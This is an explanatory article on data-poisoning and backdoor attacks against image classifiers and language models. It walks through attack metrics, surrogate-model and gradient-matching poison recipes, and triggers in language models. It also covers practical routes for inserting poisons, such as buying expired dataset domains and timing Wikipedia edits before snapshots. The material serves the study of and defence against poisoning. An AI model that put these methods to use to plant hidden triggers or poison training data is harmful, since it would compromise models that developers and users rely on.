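# Weak-adversary data poisoning: planting backdoors with a few samples and no knowledge of the model

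## Training data, backdoors and how an attack is measured

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on these examples, called poisons. The attacker can use them to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour the attacker chose and the trained model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain object or phrase. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied how little an attacker needs to do this. Their weak adversary could add only a few inconspicuous samples and knew neither the model nor the rest of its training data, but still planted backdoors in face-recognition systems. Researchers have since asked the same question about large language models, which learn from text that almost anyone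 can publish.

### How a model learns from examples

Chen and colleagues motivated their work with the example of an office door that has a camera in place of a badge reader. The software behind the camera is a classifier, which takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, here the employees' names. To build it, the developer labels photographs with the right names and uses them to train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. When the network gets a name wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right name would score a little higher next time. The network learns to tell faces apart from these examples, without hand-written rules. In an image model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers might learn to detect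 edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

A false example therefore changes the weights in the same way as a true one. Suppose the training set contains 50 photographs of different people, all wearing the same model of purple sunglasses and all labeled with the chief executive's name. The training algorithm has no way to check the labels, so it adjusts the weights to reduce the errors measured against them. Associating the sunglasses with the executive is an efficient way to do that, because the sunglasses are the one thing the pictures share. If hardly anyone else in the training set wears those sunglasses, the association adds almost no error on the other photographs.

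A language model has no fixed list of labels. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token after another. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through it over weeks or months, and the text supplies its own answers, because the next word is already on the page. Post-training then adapts this base model for use. Supervised fine-tuning, for instance, continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, while reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. (Image classifiers can go through pretraining and fine-tuning too. The difference that matters here is the open-ended output.)

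A poison for the door lock is a photograph labeled with a false name. In pretraining, a poison can be a document in which the attacker's text follows the trigger. In fine-tuning, it can be a prompt that contains the trigger, paired with the answer the attacker wants.

### Three aims of poisoning

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. For example, someone who mislabels enough photographs can stop a lock from recognising employees. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and traces the earliest known cases to security software, first a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and then spam filters in 2008. In the spam attack, researchers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to the training examples of spam, and the filter began to discard real messages. Damage on this scale is hard to achieve with little data. *Stronger Data Poisoning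 Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains that shifting a good fraction of all predictions requires substantial changes to the model, and that the attacker's difficulty is turning control of 1% of the training data into a 10% rise in errors. The damage is also easy to notice, because the usual performance figures drop. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that most such attacks would fail a validation stage, in which the model is tested on held-back examples before it goes into use.

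Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want a face-recognition lock to mistake a dismissed contractor for the chief executive. The lock would still identify everyone else correctly, and the contractor would not need to wear or carry anything special, but the attack would work only for the contractor. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding several photographs of the contractor to the training set under the executive's name. Research has therefore mostly focused on the harder case in which the attacker cannot change the labels.

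A backdoor ties the wrong answer to a trigger, which can be added to any input. The system at the door identifies anyone wearing the purple sunglasses as the chief executive. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data, since someone has to get the poisons into the training set and someone has to present the trigger later. Presenting the trigger is trivial at a door. With a language model, the attacker may not be the person typing, but the trigger can reach the model in other ways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a trigger on a web page that makes a model unusable whenever it retrieves the page.

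The literature does not use these terms consistently. Chen and colleagues call their backdoor attacks "targeted", and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* treats backdoors as a subtype of targeted attack. NIST separates backdoor attacks from targeted ones, which is more useful for discussing weak adversaries because a backdoor trigger has to work on faces or sentences that the attacker has never seen.

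### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Before installing the lock, the developer tests it on photographs that were not used in training and counts the correct answers. Unless one of those photographs happens to show the purple sunglasses, the test does not activate the backdoor that the poisons planted, so the lock can score the same as one without a backdoor. Testing on ten times as many ordinary photographs would only measure that score more precisely.

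The word "backdoor" comes from conventional software, where it can mean a hidden password that lets an intruder in while the program behaves normally for everyone else. A tester who does not know the password has to guess it, and the same is true of a trigger in a language model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example of a model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in the question, and the model learns to give the correct capital regardless. However, a fraction of the training examples start with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in these the answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The trained model's everyday behaviour does not reveal the phrase. The phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Trying them all at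 a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years.

That figure overstates the difficulty if phrases close to the trigger also work, or if the tester can search more effectively than by blind guessing. Both possibilities matter for defence, but neither helps a developer who runs only the standard tests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors.

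### Measuring a backdoor

In the door example, the purple sunglasses are the trigger, which Chen and colleagues called the backdoor key. The chief executive's name is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. A trigger need not be an object or a single string of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as an implanted rule, and lists earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Language models usually have no target label in the strict sense, so the attacker specifies a target behaviour instead, such as agreeing with the user or switching from English to German.

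**Attack success rate** is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 1,000 photographs show people in the purple sunglasses and the lock identifies 930 of them as the chief executive, the attack success rate is 93%. The executive's own photographs have to stay out of this count, since naming the executive correctly is no achievement for the attacker. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) writes the rule as

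$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is a set of test inputs that do not belong to the target class, $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ is the model and $y_t$ is the target label.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the confidence threshold and the baseline. A security system may refuse to act when the classifier gives its chosen label a low probability. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85 and treated the rest as "not sure". If a lock with that rule gives a sunglasses wearer a 0.6 probability of being the executive, it stays shut and the attack fails. Even a clean lock might mistake some wearers for the executive, because sunglasses hide the eyes, so this baseline error rate should be subtracted. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) addresses this by running the backdoored model and a clean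 counterpart on the same triggered samples. If the clean lock makes the mistake on 3% of them and the poisoned lock on 93%, the backdoor accounts for 90 percentage points.

Researchers tend to aim for success rates close to 100%, a habit that *Low-ASR Backdoors* says has also influenced how defences are designed and evaluated. An intruder might settle for much less. If each attempt at the door worked 20% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would give a 67% chance of getting in. (Attempts by one person in the same light would hardly be independent, so this is a rough guide.)

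**Clean accuracy** is how often the model behaves correctly when the trigger is absent. It should be compared with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model, because a large drop would alert the model's owner to the attack. Khilar's models answered only about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but a backdoor that leaves accuracy at that level gives the owner no reason to look further. The term can also have a narrower meaning. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, it is the share of outputs that stay in the original language when the trigger is absent, so a model could score perfectly while writing badly.

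**Near-trigger accuracy** is how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. In the door example, the test uses photographs of people in other sunglasses. If 990 out of 1,000 are not identified as the chief executive, near-trigger accuracy is 99%. Chen and colleagues reported the reverse quantity, the attack success rate with a wrong key. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this measurement, so even low-confidence misidentifications counted against the attack. The attacker wants this rate to be zero, because a backdoor that opens for any dark glasses will soon be discovered and strangers can use it too.

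Backdoors vary in how precisely they respond to their trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoors left near-trigger accuracy intact. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored language models, and The Hacker News (2026), covering research at Microsoft, describes "fuzzy" triggers, which are partial or approximate versions of the original that still set off the backdoor. A high attack success rate doesn't show how precise a backdoor is, so near-trigger accuracy needs a separate test.

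When the attacker wants a model to produce gibberish, there is no single target output to count, so Anthropic and its collaborators measured perplexity instead. Perplexity is low when each token is about what the model would predict and high when the tokens look random. The researchers had the model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text. As with attack success rate and clean accuracy, a successful attack shows a large effect with the trigger and ordinary behaviour without it.

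### Poison count and poison rate

The size of an attack can be given as a poison count or a poison rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training set. *EntropyScan* (2026) defines the poison rate as that number divided by the total number of training samples. Fifty poisoned samples among 600,000 images, about the size of the dataset in the 2017 study, give a rate of roughly 0.008%, or one image in 12,000. Among 6 million images, the same 50 give a rate of about 0.0008%, although the attacker has done the same amount of work.

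A poisoning rate also depends on whether it is calculated over the whole dataset or over one label. The 2017 dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each. Fifty poisons under one person's name are a negligible part of the whole dataset but nearly a tenth of the images with that label. If the dataset grew tenfold, the overall rate would be the same whether the added images showed new people or the people already in it. The label's rate would stay at nearly a tenth in the first case and fall to about 1% in the second.

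For language models, it also matters whether poison is measured in documents or tokens, because documents differ in length. Souly and colleagues used poisoned pretraining documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of a training set of 260 billion. An attacker with one web page in the training data can raise the share of poisoned tokens by making the page longer, but it still counts as one poisoned document.

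If success depends on the poisoning rate, an attacker who needs 50 poisons among 600,000 images needs 500 among 6 million, so larger datasets offer some protection. If it depends on the count, 50 images are still enough and the extra clean data offers no protection. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the rate matters and gave the attacker a fixed percentage, 0.1% in the work of Zhang and colleagues (2024). For 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length above. Both possibilities are plausible, since more clean data might dilute the poisons, but larger models also learn from fewer examples. Only experiments that vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisons fixed can show whether count or rate matters.

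## What the weak adversary is denied, and what stronger attackers gain

Chen and colleagues limited their attacker to only fifty poisons among 600,000 images and gave it no access to the victim's model, its training or the rest of its data. Other researchers lifted some of these limits, and their attackers could succeed without a trigger, without false labels, or without touching the original training data. Much of that extra power depends on knowing which model the victim will use.

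### The conditions of 2017

A classifier $f_\theta$ has an architecture $f$, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and parameters $\theta$, the values that training gives its weights. The developer has a training set $D$ of $N$ pairs, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. The attacker picks a target label $y^t$ and a trigger $k$, makes $n$ poisons and slips them in, so that the developer trains on

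$$D^{\text{poison}} = D \cup \{(x^p_i, y^p_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad n \ll N.$$

Let $\Sigma(k)$ be the set of all inputs the attacker can make with the trigger, such as photographs of anyone in the purple sunglasses. The attacker wants $\Pr(f_\theta(x^b) = y^t)$ to be high, say above 90%, for every input $x^b$ in $\Sigma(k)$. Clean accuracy must stay the same as it would be without the poisons. The attacker must do this without knowing $f$, $D$ or $\theta$, and with a trigger that people would hardly notice in the poisons.

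An attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture cannot calculate how changing a poisoned sample would change the victim's weights, or pick a trigger to which that particular network responds strongly. Chen and colleagues also argue that access to a company's model is expensive, and that an attack built around one model may fail once the company retrains or replaces it.

Without the training set, the attacker cannot simulate the training run, look for images that are already hard for the network to classify, or check that the trigger is rare. If half the office wears purple sunglasses in the clean photographs, the network will learn to ignore them, and the attacker will not find out until they try to get through the door.

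The condition on $\theta$ matters because many developers download a public network and retrain only its last layer. An attacker who knows which network they downloaded knows nearly all of $\theta$ before making the poisons, and the condition excludes this. When developers train every layer, the condition is redundant, because the final weights do not exist until the network has trained on the poisons.

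Because $n$ must be much smaller than $N$, the attacker cannot rely on poisoning a large share of the training set. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier work let the attacker supply a significant proportion of it, for example 20%. An inconspicuous trigger makes it less likely that reviewers will notice and delete the poisoned samples, or that strangers will discover the trigger and use the backdoor. The attack also cannot work by wrecking the model, because the model must remain accurate on clean data.

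### Attackers with more access

An attacker who trains the model has the most freedom. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who sends data and an architecture to an outside firm and gets back a trained network. The customer tests the network on held-out data, and the dishonest trainer may do anything that passes this test, including adding mislabeled images, changing the training settings and writing weights by hand. The paper's backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a trigger the size of a sticky note.

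Gu and colleagues needed the extra freedom in some of their experiments on handwritten digits, where the poisoned network did not train properly until they changed settings such as the step size. A weak adversary could not have fixed this problem or even known about it. Gu and colleagues also found neurons (single computing units) that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them. This made the backdoor stronger after a later user retrained the network on Swedish signs. Multiplying by 20 lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

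*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has a finished model but no training data. The attacker downloads the model, alters it and publishes the altered version. The attacker derives the trigger from the network instead of picking one and teaching it to the network. To do this, the attacker chooses a shape, such as a small logo, finds an internal neuron that the pixels in that area can influence, and adjusts those pixels to raise the neuron's value, in one example from 0.1 to 10. To replace the missing training data, the attacker changes an average face until the network confidently labels it as a certain person, and repeats this for every name. Retraining the later layers on these artificial faces, with and without the trigger, ties the neuron to the target label. Across five networks, the trigger worked on about 97% of inputs, and the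 alteration added an average of 2.35% to the errors on ordinary data.

An arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger in this attack, because it has only a small, uniform effect on most neurons of an already trained network. The weak adversary has an advantage here, because if the poisons are present while the network is still forming its features, the network can learn to detect an ordinary pair of sunglasses.

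In three further studies, the victim controls the training, and the attacker has knowledge instead. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes knowledge of the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In its main experiments the attacker has all four, also chooses the poisons' labels, and mostly tries to cause general errors. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) and *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), the attacker cannot choose labels and wants the victim's model to misclassify one particular, unaltered image. These attacks are therefore targeted and need no trigger.

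| Study | Knowledge of the model | Access to training data | Control of training | Control of labels | Number of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Yes | 10% of the set was enough for digits |
| Liu and colleagues | Full, including weights | None; the attacker generates substitutes | Retrains part of a finished model | Yes, in the retraining data | None in the original set |
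| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Full, or all but the learning algorithm | Full | None | Yes | Up to 20 added to 100 samples; 10 added to 1,000 for a deep network |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Architecture and pretrained weights | None | None | No | 1 if the victim retrains only the last layer; about 50 if all layers |
| Geiping and colleagues | Architecture | Only the images to be altered | None | No | Usually under 1% of the set |
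| Chen and colleagues | None | None, but similar images | None | Yes | 5 to a few hundred, among about 600,000 |

The last column needs care because the datasets differ so much in size. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the poison rate at 1% while changing the training set's size, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. They concluded that equal percentages do not make two attacks comparable.

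### Designing poisons on a surrogate model

The dismissed contractor wants the door to open without wearing anything special. An attacker who does not control the labels can only contribute photographs that a reviewer would label correctly. The attacker might slightly change the pixels in real pictures of the chief executive so that they still look like the executive but cause a network trained on them to mistake the contractor for the executive.

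The method of Shafahi and colleagues works on the network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for an image. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$, $x^t$ for the contractor's photograph and $b$ for an ordinary photograph of the executive. The poison is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the contractor in the network's representation of faces. The second keeps it visually close to the executive's photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker starts from $b$ and alternates between a small step that reduces the first term and a small step back towards $b$.

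Suppose the victim retrains only the last layer, which separates people by a boundary in feature space. The boundary has to move to put the poison on the executive's side, and the contractor, who lies very close to the poison, usually ends up on that side too. In an experiment with photographs of dogs and fish, a single poison caused the intended error in all 1,099 trials. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the task was unusually favourable to the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for only 1,801 training images and could fit them all.

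When the victim retrained all the layers, a single poison failed. Retraining changed the network's features instead of its boundary, which moved the poison back among the ordinary images of its class but left the target image where it was. The researchers had to use about 50 poisons and blend a faint copy of the target image into each, and in one test this attack worked about 60% of the time. Knowing the pretrained weights is therefore most useful to an attacker when the victim won't retrain them.

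To plan for a victim who trains everything, the attacker has to take the training itself into account. Let $\delta$ stand for the changes to the poisons and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the stated label a low probability. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x^t),\, y^t\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D^{\text{poison}}(\delta)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

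The right-hand side is the victim's entire training run, so in principle the attacker would have to train a new network to evaluate each small change to a pixel. Earlier methods avoided this with a formula that works only for simple learning algorithms and needs a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a digit-reading network with about 450,000 parameters, for which the table would have some 200 billion entries. They instead trained for a limited number of steps and then retraced those steps backwards, calculating how the poison had influenced the result. *MetaPoison* (2020) used a different approximation and was the first to make correctly labeled poisons work on deep networks trained from scratch, but it required a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues put its full version at nearly 9,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

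Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper way. Training changes the weights by following gradients, which give the direction that reduces the loss fastest. One gradient, $g_t$, would teach the network that the contractor is the executive. The victim will never compute it, because the contractor's photograph is not in the training set. But if the poisons' combined gradient, $g_p$, points the same way, the victim will move the weights in that direction anyway while learning the poisons' correct labels. The attacker therefore minimises

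$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|},$$

which is 0 when the two gradients have the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The victim's network does not exist yet, so the attacker computes both gradients on a surrogate model, a network of the attacker's own that stands in for the victim's.

1. The attacker trains or downloads a clean surrogate and freezes its weights.
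2. On the surrogate, the attacker calculates $g_t$ from the target image and the desired wrong label.
3. The attacker takes some genuine images of the target class and gives them small random changes.
4. The attacker calculates $g_p$ for these images, and from it how each pixel affects $\mathcal{B}$.
5. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, and cuts back any change above a fixed limit, such as 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
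6. After several hundred rounds from several random starting points, the attacker keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

This took less than four hours on a graphics processor for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues estimated that *MetaPoison* would take over 500 days. Altering 0.05% of the images made newly trained networks misclassify the chosen image 80% of the time.

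The attacker aligns the gradients for a single set of weights, but the victim's weights keep changing, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss falls at each step if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned, but they didn't prove that the gradients will stay aligned. They measured the alignment in one poisoned network, where it stayed positive throughout training, and in a clean network, where it turned negative after the first phase.

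Small details of the victim's training can also weaken the poisons. Many developers randomly shift, crop and flip their training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not allowed for it. When the attacker applied the same random changes during step 4, the rate rose back to about 91%.

### How well such poisons transfer

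All of this assumes that the surrogate resembles the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using spam and malware detectors. Poisons designed on one linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence, did about as much damage to another. They did less but still noticeable damage to a small neural network, while poisons designed on the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. For handwritten digits, poisons designed on a linear classifier had no effect on a deep network, and poisons designed on the deep network did no more damage to the linear classifier than random mislabeling.

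Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that earlier attacks with correctly labeled poisons assumed complete knowledge of the victim, and they designed poisons to work on unknown networks. Their attack, convex polytope, surrounds the target image with poisons in feature space instead of placing one poison on top of it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested this attack and several others in the same way, averaging over 100 trials. In settings close to those of the original papers, Shafahi and colleagues' method succeeded 92% of the time, convex polytope 88%, and a backdoor attack that hides its trigger from reviewers 69%. All three fell below 20% on architectures other than the surrogate's.

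The researchers also built a stricter benchmark, with tighter limits on visible changes and a victim that retrains only the last layer. Its best attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the victim used the surrogate's own feature layers, but only 8.5% of the time on architectures the attacker had not seen. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its success rate fell from 100% to 10.5%. Neither of the two backdoor attacks in the benchmark exceeded 10% even against the known network, so their success rates could not fall much further.

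Flipping the target photograph left to right also reduced the success of Shafahi and colleagues' method to 7%. A contractor who turns up at a door will never look exactly like the photograph used in the attacker's calculation, so this sensitivity may be as serious a limit as not knowing the network's architecture. A backdoor attacker also has to handle varied poses, but can include them in the poisons.

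Gradient matching does better. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, poisons designed on a ResNet-18 network succeeded 45% of the time on new copies of it, 36% on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on the less similar VGG11. Designing the poisons on six surrogate networks, two of each architecture, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%, but the surrogates then included every victim's architecture. An attacker evidently doesn't need to know exactly which architecture the victim uses if it is among the surrogates, but this experiment did not test architectures outside that set.

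They came closer to one with Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing which model it uses. In five runs with one target image, the wrong label was always among the model's top five predictions but came first only once. An attacker who needs the wrong label to come first, for example to get a door to open, would have succeeded in one run out of five.

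These low rates do not carry over to the attack of Chen and colleagues, because they never optimised anything for a particular network. Almost any learning algorithm can use a visible pattern that always comes with the same label to predict that label. They planted backdoors in two quite different face-recognition networks without designing poisons for either, although one trigger needed about ten times as many poisons on the second network. So the main effect of not knowing the model is that the weak adversary can't be sure how many poisons will be enough. Gradient methods need a good surrogate largely because their attackers have given up control of the labels.

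### How weak is "weak"?

Chen and colleagues describe their assumptions as the weakest in the poisoning literature. That is fair as far as knowledge of the model goes, but controlling the labels gives the attacker considerable power. Every poison in their experiments carries the target label, regardless of who is in the picture. If a company's staff looked at each photograph and typed in the name themselves, they would label the man in the purple sunglasses with his own name, or discard his photograph because they didn't recognize him. Shafahi and colleagues object that assuming control over labels excludes such cases. The 2017 attack suits an insider on the data-collection team, which is how Chen and colleagues present it.

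Having "no knowledge of the training data" also restricts the attacker less than it might seem to. The researchers divided one collection of YouTube faces into non-overlapping parts for training, making poisons and testing, so the attacker's pictures came from the same source as the victim's and had gone through the same alignment. The collection consists of frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, about two videos each. Unless the split kept whole videos together, some of the attacker's pictures were nearly identical to ones in the victim's training set.

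Taking the poisons from the same source as the other photographs probably helps the attacker, because the sunglasses are then the main thing that sets the poisons apart. If the poisons came from a phone and all the other photographs from the office camera, the network might learn to associate the look of phone pictures with the executive, and wearing the sunglasses at the door would have little effect. Chen and colleagues saw some of this difficulty when they tested real glasses in front of a real camera, since the poisons then had to include camera photographs as well as edited images. In the terms of Muñoz-González and colleagues, Chen's attacker has surrogate data, meaning data from a similar source, but does not use it to train a surrogate model.

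The attacker also has to control the input when using the backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues count this as a shortcoming, because a guard at an entrance may tell visitors to take their glasses off. In their own attack, the attacker doesn't alter the input but has to choose the target photograph in advance.

The conditions are therefore independent, and "weak" and "strong" do not form a single scale. Liu and colleagues give their attacker all the model's weights but no training data, while Muñoz-González and colleagues, in their transfer experiments, give theirs all the training data but withhold the learning algorithm. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) provides a general framework that varies the attacker's assumed powers along separate dimensions. Its own poisoning attack is also hard to rank on a single scale. The attack was built to get past existing defences, but Shafahi and colleagues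 point out that the poisons have to fill at least 12.5% of every batch, the small group of examples used for each update of the weights, so the attacker needs either a great many poisons or control over the order of training.

For language models, the condition on labels almost disappears. Pretraining text supplies its own labels, so a stranger who publishes a web page can set them, which would take an insider in the office-door example. Fine-tuning is closer to that example, because a reviewer may read both the prompt and its bad answer.

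Pretraining studies that assume a fixed percentage of poisoned data, such as the 0.1% of Zhang and colleagues, assume an attacker who has little knowledge but can poison a large volume of data. Souly and colleagues found that the attacker needs far less data. A near-constant number of documents worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the attacker did not have to optimise the text for any of them. In some smaller experiments, they also varied how the poisoned samples were distributed during training. A weak adversary could not control this, so those experiments help to explain the attack more than they show what such an adversary could do.

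Their attacker does not have to meet the 2017 standard of concealment, though. A document that teaches a model to produce gibberish after a trigger contains gibberish itself, and anyone who read it would notice. The attack relies on nobody reading it, which is a reasonable assumption for text collected from the web in bulk. Schwarzschild and colleagues observed in 2020 that proper vetting was often infeasible for large scraped datasets, and gave examples with about 9 million and 233 million samples. An automatic filter might still catch such documents. Souly and colleagues show how few are enough once they are in the training set, which does not establish that they would get past a filter.

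## How an insider or outsider gets samples into the training set

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied how an attacker would gain that ability, and found that an outsider could do so cheaply by putting content on the web at the right address or the right time. Chen and colleagues considered an insider who helps to collect a company's photographs. Contractors and people who contribute to shared datasets fall between insiders and outsiders.

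| Route | What the attacker needs | Control over labels | What can stop the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the web | A web page, an expired domain or a comment box | Full for text; for captioned images, only the choice of which images to replace | Moderators, crawlers and filters |
| Contributing to a shared dataset | An account on the site that hosts it | Full, within the contribution | The dataset's maintainers, or developers who check it before use |
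| Labelling or writing examples as a contractor | A contract with the developer or one of its suppliers | Full, within the contractor's own work | Checks on submitted work |
| Working in the in-house data team | A job there, or a team member's account | Full | Colleagues who look at the samples |

### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Storing and distributing the images would be expensive and could break privacy or copyright rules, so each developer downloads them from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's creators and its later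 users see different images.

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images that a dataset's published list links to there, but can't edit the captions or labels, which are part of the list. Suppose a list of face photographs includes pictures of a chief executive on an expired domain. The buyer replaces them with pictures of other people in purple sunglasses, which are still labeled with the executive's name. This is the same kind of mislabeled poison that Chen and colleagues used.

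In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that the dataset still linked to. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 celebrity photographs. Those 600 or so photographs may show hundreds of different people, so an attacker who needs fifty under one name might not find them. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

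This only matters if people still download the images. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset and those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since a developer who splits a download across several IP addresses would not meet the 90% condition.

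They also poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures to captions. For each of ten pictures, they chose an unrelated object, such as an apple, and replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned that object, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with the picture. The model then misidentified six of the ten pictures as their chosen objects. These targeted attacks used no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how many swapped images a backdoor would need.

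The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The dataset's publisher lists a hash for every image, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

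Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would lose most of the data. LAION-400M's hashes are optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

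The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The reviewers are right that the remedy was already known, but a weak adversary can still exploit developers who haven't applied it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

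An attacker who can't keep control of a web page may still be able to change it for a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. If a snapshot includes a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the article. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

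At the time of the study, snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at about the same speed each time, so the researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict roughly when the next one would reach any given article. Their predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

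An edit made too early may be undone before the snapshot, and one made too late misses it. Let $\hat t_i$ be the predicted time for article $i$ and $a$ an adjustment that the attacker makes to every prediction. The researchers knew the true time only to within an interval from $t_i^{\text{low}}$ to $t_i^{\text{high}}$. They calculated a lower bound on the share of malicious edits that would end up in the snapshot:

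$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\; t_i^{\text{high}})\big) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the snapshot. The last factor is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 otherwise. Both factors assume the worst case within the interval. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 0.065, the source of the often-quoted figure of 6.5% of Wikipedia, which is a share of articles, not of words or tokens.

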